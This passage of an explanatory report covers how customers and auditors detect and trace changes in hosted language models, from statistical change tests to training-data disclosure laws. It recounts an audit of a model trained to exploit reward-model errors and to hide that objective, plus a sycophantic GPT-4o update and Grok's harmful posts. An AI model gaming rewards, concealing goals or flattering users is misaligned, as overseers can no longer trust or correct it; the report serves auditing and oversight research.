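| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
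| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Part of this imbalance is expected because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. The hosted version of such a model can change even when its published weights don't, because each company that hosts it chooses its own software, hardware and numerical precision for the weights.

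At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes, so the absence of any is probably not luck. OpenAI's products may still have changed, because the endpoints serve versions for software developers, including one dated August 2024 in its name, whereas the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 went to ChatGPT users. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but the rule used in the field was far less sensitive, and its high threshold would have missed small updates.

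The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from the providers, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing these endpoints with border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely start of the answer. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, and the endpoint then always starts its answer with the same token.

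The effect comes from the temperature $T$, by which the system divides the model's score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose that only two tokens matter and that the first one's score is higher by $d$. The probability of the first token is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

The table shows how this probability changes when a small update raises $d$ by 0.01. Before the update, the tokens were tied in the middle column and their scores were 1 apart in the last column.

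| Temperature | Tied before the update | Scores 1 apart before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

More generally, raising $d$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes $p$ by about $\delta\,p(1-p)/T$. The random variation in a single sampled token has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The squared ratio of signal to noise is therefore

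$$\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

With a tie, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4 and the ratio grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-|d|/T}$, much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio falls to zero. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a border input extremely sensitive and an ordinary prompt useless. Chauvin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole vocabulary of tokens.

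Exact ties between token scores should almost never occur at unlimited precision. In practice, computers round the scores, and small fluctuations between requests can tip a near-tie either way. To find inputs with such near-ties, called border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The auditor then samples each remaining prompt 50 times to record its normal mix of first tokens.

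Later checks sample each of five border inputs three times. One input would not be enough, because if an unchanged endpoint returns two tokens equally often, all three samples will match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is about one in 1,000.

This method had a detection score of 0.90 on altered copies of nine small models, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method scored 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

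The researchers next searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and including endpoints that answered only when allowed to reason first raised it to 78%. That is more than three times the share of endpoints that return log probabilities. They chose endpoints that cost at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the result may not hold for the most expensive models.

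In separate monitoring that began earlier, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public record confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many weights. Two of the other changes, in copies of a DeepSeek model hosted by different providers, may reflect a similar replacement.

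### What an alarm leaves open

All three tests detect a difference in the distribution of outputs, but such a difference can be trivial. One of the suspected changes on Chutes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues think it was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. By contrast, replacing one Mistral model with another affected every answer. An alarm does not directly show whether a change is trivial or substantial.

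The size of the statistic is only a weak guide to how much a change matters, because harmless changes in wording can be larger than harmful ones. If a model starts putting a formatting mark before its programs, the first token changes completely and a customer's software may stop working. If it gives worse medical advice but begins with the same words as before, a test of the first token may show almost no change. Such a test could miss some changes entirely. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the end-of-answer token more likely, which need not affect how answers begin.

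An alarm also does not identify the cause, because new weights, a new system prompt, different hardware and a serving fault can all change the probabilities. Fine-tuning on code changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles, so even the subject of the prompt that set off the alarm is weak evidence of what the provider did.

### A fixed regression set

A customer needs tests based on their own work to learn whether a change matters to them. A regression set is a fixed collection of prompts, with a check for each answer, that the customer runs on every version of the model. The name comes from software engineering, where a regression is the loss of something that used to work. Running the set costs more than a one-token alarm, but a failed check shows which task got worse.

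Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest grouping the prompts by type of risk and setting a minimum result for each type, so that a good average can't hide a failure in one of them. In their example of an assistant that writes database code, at least 95% of programs might have to pass their tests, all structured data would have to follow the required format, and no code could contain a known security flaw. If a new version fails any of these requirements, the company reviews it before using it.

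Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable, but structured data varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest that the provider had changed something without notice, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness is at least as plausible. They acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and that there is no good rule yet for how many runs are enough.

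A test that requires zero failures also needs many runs to be informative. If 25 answers contain no security flaw, the true rate of flawed answers could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 answers, all without a security flaw.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on a second, fresh set of prompts as well, because users' requests change. They also propose measuring how often two versions choose different types of outcome for the same request, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person:

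$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x)\ne g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$. A positive value identifies requests that someone should review, though some of the differences may be improvements. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so Abbas and colleagues advise scoring correctness too.

Accuracy alone can hide many such differences. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by 4.2 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to about 8% of its answers could have gone from right to wrong, and up to about 4% from wrong to right. A customer who relied on the answers that became wrong would have noticed a much larger problem than the 4.2-point drop suggests.

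### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a version passes 90% of the tests and the customer wants to notice a fall to 85%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the rule that the smallest difference detectable at this standard is 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false-alarm limit, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

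With $n$ independent prompts per version, the standard error of the difference between pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Setting 2.8 times this equal to the difference and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times(0.09+0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

The number rises quickly for smaller falls:

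| Fall in the pass rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 60 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 87.5% | 2,500 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 |

The 2023 programming test had only 50 problems. That was plenty to show that the share of code that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. But chance alone would produce a difference as large as the rise from 52% to 70% about 6% of the time, so the evidence that the June version wrote better programs is fairly weak.

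The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Using the same prompts for both versions and comparing the results prompt by prompt usually takes fewer. If 7% of the prompts newly fail and 2% newly pass, the pass rate falls by the same 5 points, but the customer needs only about 275 prompts:

$$n = \frac{7.84\times(0.07+0.02-0.05^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 275$$

The saving depends on how often the versions disagree, which the customer does not know in advance, so 680 is a safer number for planning.

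The prompts also have to be independent. Six wordings of one question provide less information than six separate questions, because a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. For example, if results for different wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, 180 prompts made from 30 questions provide about as much information as 51 independent prompts. Kaplan therefore treats each question with all its wordings as a single unit.

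### Comparing a model with itself

An unchanged model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. Asking the same questions twice changed 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's, so randomness can explain only a minor part of the 27%. A 6% difference between the versions would have been very weak evidence of a change, because two runs of the June version differed by more than that.

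Kaplan studied dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight, and asked each model every question twice to compare the two runs. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Of 40 such comparisons, two appeared statistically significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance.

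The next step in the experiment was to fine-tune two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful. The clearest effects were on particular dispositions, and in a preliminary test an overall score for seven dispositions did not change. This supports reporting each type of risk separately, although each type then needs enough questions of its own. With only 35 harmful requests, the smallest change the test could detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the model and its settings.

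Whether the model reasoned before answering mattered more than any other setting. One copy of Qwen3.5 9B was trained on advice that was 75% harmful. With reasoning on, it gave the desired answer to the questions about resources and influence about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off it did so 30 points less often. A customer who tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could miss a large change. These were deliberate changes to small models, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary updates have such an effect.

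### A monitoring routine

These results suggest a routine that combines a cheap alarm with a slower test:

1. **Pin the version.** Ask for a dated version by its full name, because a provider can redirect a general name to a newer model at any time. Kaplan cites an experiment that used the same general name for ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A pinned name is still not a guarantee, as the Mistral replacement showed, and providers eventually withdraw old versions.
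2. **Record a baseline.** Run the regression set at least twice on the pinned version and save the full answers with the date, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting. The difference between the runs is the normal rate of self-disagreement. The saved answers can also supply word counts for comparison with later versions, and a few dated questions will help to show whether a new version has learned from newer text.
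3. **Run a cheap alarm often.** Use log probabilities if the endpoint returns them, and border inputs if it does not. An hourly test at the ordinary 5% level would produce about 440 false alarms a year, so the threshold must be much stricter, or the change must last for several days before it counts.
4. **Run the regression set after an alarm and before adopting a new release.** Use the same settings as for the baseline, compare the versions prompt by prompt, and report each type of risk separately. Run it occasionally without an alarm too, since a test of the first token can miss changes later in the answer.
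5. **Read the answers that changed.** If the cause is a new format, a small correction to the prompt or the customer's software may be enough. If the answers themselves are worse, the customer can stay on the old version while it remains available, or switch to another model. After accepting a new version, record a new baseline for it.

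## Finding the cause of a detected change

An alarm shows that an endpoint's answers have changed, but new training data are only one possible cause. In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models, rather than to training.

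### Three serving faults at Anthropic

One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose first message went to a wrong server would probably get the same server for follow-up messages.

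Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a bad configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai greeting and a program could contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault was harder to find. Before Claude's software picks a token, it keeps only the most probable ones, up to a total probability such as 0.99. Some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. As a simplified example, a probability of 0.701 becomes about 0.699 in the 16-bit format. If one step records 0.701 as the highest probability and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value reaches it, the software discards the most probable token.

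In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and installed a workaround. In late August 2025, it fixed the underlying rounding problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending partly on how many requests the chips were processing together. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

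Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late that month. Its routine tests had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The damage was also hard to measure because it affected only a small share of requests. If Sonnet 4 normally passes 90% of a set of tests and its pass rate is 20 points lower on misrouted requests, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall pass rate by 0.16 points. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting that drop would take about 555,000 prompts per version. In the worst hour, the drop would be 3.2 points, which would still take about 1,600 prompts per version to detect.

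Other things slowed the investigation too. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. The bug in the approximate method could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic finished the last repairs in mid-September.

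Changing a system's instructions can also alter its behaviour without new training. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI again blamed its instructions, which a software update had changed, rather than the model itself.

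### Clues available from outside

Outsiders cannot swap a model's weights to isolate the cause, so they usually have to infer it from the pattern of the change.

Comparing providers is often the most useful step. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The corrupted tokens appeared only on Anthropic's service. A customer who had sent enough identical prompts to all three would have had good reason to suspect the serving systems. A change under a pinned version name also suggests a serving problem, because the name is supposed to refer to fixed weights.

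Neither observation rules out new weights, however. Together AI, for example, replaced one Mistral model with another and kept accepting requests under the old name, so the weights changed at only one provider. If the change appears at every provider at once, a new version from the developer is more likely, although the cause could also be software that the providers share.

It also helps to know whether the change affects every request. If 16 of 100 identical requests get strange answers and the rest look the same as before, a fault on some of the machines is a good explanation. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, they should then fall into two groups instead of all shifting together. The main alternative explanation is a gradual release or an A/B test of a new model. Repeating the test over several days can help distinguish these, because a successful release should eventually reach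 every request, while a repaired fault should disappear.

Anthropic's system tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so the routing fault could look constant to one customer and be invisible to another. Tests should therefore use new conversations and, if possible, several accounts. A constant change is less helpful for identifying the cause, because most of the other possible causes affect every request.

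Knowledge of more recent events is the best evidence of new training data available to people outside the developer. If a model with web search turned off can answer questions about events from months that the previous version's knowledge didn't cover, a serving fault cannot explain the difference. A system prompt could supply a few recent facts, but hardly hundreds. Newer knowledge does not establish that the newer text caused the change in behaviour. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, the flattery probably had more to do with user ratings than with the fresher data. A lack of newer knowledge does not rule out retraining either, because a developer can retrain a model on old text or on insecure code without adding any knowledge of recent events.

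New verbal habits suggest a change in training text or rewards, particularly when the words fit their context. A goblin in a joke about a dirty oven is a habit, whereas a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer looks more like a fault in token selection. But a playful system prompt or a lower temperature can also produce new verbal habits. It is also not possible to tell from the words alone whether a habit came from human writing, generated text or a reward.

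The customer can then remove the instructions and try again. If the habit persists, it probably comes from the weights. If it disappears, it depended on the instructions, but training may still have contributed, as it did for the student model that favoured wolves mainly under its default system prompt. Customers can remove only the instructions they control, so people talking to Grok on X could not remove xAI's.

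Taken together, these clues can make a strong case that the weights have changed. They rarely show which text or reward changed them.

### An audit with the training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic that tested how much it helps to have access to training data. One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective. Four teams who knew nothing about its training then tried to find out what was wrong with it and why.

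The researchers first continued pretraining the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on synthetic documents that described a fictional Oxford study. The study had found 52 errors in how reward models score answers. Supposedly, these models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even when it didn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor.

The researchers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors. It also began exploiting the other five, which had appeared only in the documents. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Versions not trained on the documents showed much less of this behaviour. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal the objective when asked.

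Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample contained 4.5 million pieces of pretraining text, about 70,000 fine-tuning examples and about 10,000 high-scoring answers from reinforcement learning. Only about 450 of the pretraining pieces, or 0.01%, came from the planted documents. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers.

| Team | Access | Route to the planted documents | Hours | Total researcher-hours |
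|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Internal features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Conversations, then internal features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, without internal features | Conversations, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Answers only | Not found | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The internal features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Each feature tends to activate on a particular kind of text. A researcher can enter a sentence, see which features it activates, and read the training passages that activate the same features most strongly. In this exercise, the method was partly a way to search the training data.

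One researcher on the first team needed only 90 minutes. The second sentence they tried, about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors", activated a feature for errors in reward models. The passages linked to that feature included the planted documents.

The second team started by talking to the model and listing its odd habits, such as recommending a film at the end of an unrelated answer. It then found features that became active when the model changed the subject. These features led the team to a few fine-tuning examples in which the researchers had accidentally left some of the model's hidden reasoning. Later, the model was given a list of the strange behaviours the team had found, and one of the most active features led to the planted documents.

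The third team was not allowed to use sparse autoencoders. It wrote the beginning of an answer as if it were the model's private notes about what not to mention, then had the model continue. Some of the hundreds of continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found a planted document by searching for a made-up name from one of the reinforcement learning answers. The name appeared in both places because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing certain names. Marks and colleagues call this overlap an artifact of the experiment, but they think the planned search would have found the documents immediately.

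The fourth team never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the training data, it could not rule out that someone had trained the model directly on each one. The other teams could see that the data contained no examples of some of the behaviours, so a more general cause was likely. Marks and colleagues believe that the fourth team could have succeeded in principle, since the model would list all 52 errors when asked about the Oxford study by name, but the team would have had to think of that question. Only one team worked without the data, and its members were different people, so the exercise can't show how much of the gap came from access and how much from skill or luck.

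Later tests measured how well simpler searches worked. About one document in 10,000 was planted, so reading at random would take far too long. Marks and colleagues judged that a search would solve the problem quickly if one result in seven was a planted document, but not if only one in 500 was. Searching for keywords such as "AI model" worked, but most keywords describing particular errors failed. Semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, did better. It often succeeded with descriptions such as "recommending popular movies", but the auditor still needs a rough idea of what to look for.

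Two teams also noticed that the model gave the year as 2025, and spent time investigating why. The date came from the planted documents, many of which were set in that year, so it was a real trace of the added data but unrelated to the chocolate or the film recommendations. An outsider who finds newer knowledge in a model could similarly mistake it for a clue to why the model's behaviour changed.

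Tracing a change between two versions is easier than this exercise in one way, because a developer who has kept the old mix can look directly at what was added. The rules prohibited the teams from comparing the supplied data with Anthropic's ordinary training data. But tracing a change can also be much harder, because the planted documents stated the relevant information openly, and Marks and colleagues warn that their methods may work less well when a behaviour has many small causes. If a developer doubles the share of product reviews and the model becomes more enthusiastic, no single document explains the change, so the developer would have to train models on both mixes and compare them.

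### Comparing the insides of two versions

Someone with the weights of both versions can also compare their internal activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on harmful examples. One of them, named the "toxic persona" feature, was normally active on text by or about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them.

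This is stronger evidence than a difference in activity alone, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. It also helps explain why training on insecure code can affect answers about other subjects. But it identifies a cause inside the model, so an investigator who did not already know about the harmful examples would still have to find them in the data.

Marks and colleagues tried a related method, comparing their model's features at different stages of training. They found it ineffective but did not investigate it thoroughly enough to be confident in that result. Customers of a closed model cannot make these comparisons because they never receive its weights.

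### What California's AB 2013 requires

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop those systems, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, whether or not users pay for them. It exempts a few kinds of system, such as those made only for national defence and available only to federal bodies.

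The summary must cover twelve items:

- **Content:** the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, the number of data points, and their types.
- **Rights and privacy:** whether the data include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent; whether the developer bought or licensed them; and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information.
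- **Processing and dates:** any cleaning or modification, the period in which the data were collected, and the dates on which the developer first used them.
- **Synthetic data:** whether the developer used or continues to use them.

The developer must also post documentation before releasing a substantial modification. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* defines this as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", and explicitly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. This definition seems to cover the sycophantic GPT-4o update, though what counts as material is debatable.

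A developer could comply fully with the law without revealing a large change in its training mix. The law lets developers give the number of data points as a general range, and it doesn't require them to state the share that each source supplies. If a developer increased synthetic text from 5% to 50% of the mix and kept the total about the same, most of the twelve answers could stay the same. The law also doesn't require a comparison with the previous version.

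### Two published summaries

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all of the company's systems together. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It puts the total at "trillions of tokens" and says that it began collecting data in about 2018, still does, and first used its datasets in 2021.

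Anthropic's document is longer and answers the twelve items one by one. The law firm Goodwin compares the two documents in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and notes that Anthropic says it uses a general-purpose web crawler, while OpenAI doesn't explain how it collects public data. Neither company names a specific dataset.

Johnston criticises Anthropic's disclosure in more detail in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. It refers readers to each model's documentation for collection dates, but Johnston could not find them in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. An AI detector also classified the whole disclosure as machine-written. That result is embarrassing for a legal document, but the missing dates are a more serious problem, because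 machine-written answers can still be correct.

Neither summary would show that the mix of training data had changed. OpenAI's could remain true without any change to its wording if the company stopped using one large source, doubled another or began training on far more of its own models' answers. Anthropic's approach would be better in principle because it ties the dates to each model, but this only helps if the model's documentation contains them. Both documents show that the company uses synthetic data, but most people investigating a new verbal habit would already have assumed that.

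### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Goodwin (2026), the company asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently block it.

xAI's main argument concerns trade secrets, which can count as property. The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment prohibits the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI says its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to PPC Land, xAI argues in its complaint that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too. xAI also claims that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the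 law's requirements are too vague.

The trade-secret argument is plausible for a list of named datasets but much weaker for a general summary. LawAI, a legal research organisation, gives the example of a company with a valuable new method for filtering data, which could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts these, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal any trade secrets. But the vagueness that makes the law easier to defend in court also makes the summaries less useful for tracing a behaviour change.

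In free-speech cases, courts generally allow the government to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products. xAI wants to limit this rule to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that such a limit could threaten many other disclosure laws, including financial and environmental ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in the case, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs this information to make informed decisions and that the law does not appear to place an undue burden on xAI.

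In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California filed its response on 15 July, and briefing was still under way later that month.

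The law therefore remained in force, but its enforcement is uncertain. Sokhansanj notes that it contains no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair competition. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance on how detailed a summary must be.

### The European Union's template

The European Union has developers fill in a standard form for each general-purpose model. This makes it easier to compare versions, as can be seen from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

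| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU release | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Date of form | 30 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Latest data collected | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Period of web crawling | About 2018 to August 2025 | About 2018 to December 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Amount of text, in tokens | Over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
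| Amount of video, in hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million | Over 1 million |
| OpenAI models named as sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

The last row is the most useful for tracing a behaviour change. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to generate training data for GPT-5.5, so habits such as the goblins could have passed from one model to the next through that data. The forms don't show that this happened, and OpenAI's lists of generators may be incomplete. But the forms, unlike the California summary, give outsiders a reason to compare the wording of particular pairs of models.

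The crawling dates for GPT-6 Astra start about five years earlier than those for GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have added older web pages or counted existing ones differently. The forms do not explain the change, and OpenAI's California summary still gives about 2018 as the start of its data collection.

Most of the other answers are nearly identical across the three models. The highest category starts at ten trillion tokens, so an increase from 15 to 60 trillion would not show. OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source for all three models, but the forms don't give each source's share, so a reader cannot tell whether it supplied most of the text or very little. The template asks for the most relevant web domains, but OpenAI lists types of site, such as academic repositories and government resources, instead of names.

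The forms can also miss later updates. OpenAI states that each form applies to the named model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If the company retrained GPT-6 Astra on new user ratings and kept the name, as it did with GPT-4o in April 2025, the existing form might not change. Outsiders would then have to rely on the model's answers, much like the fourth team in Anthropic's exercise.
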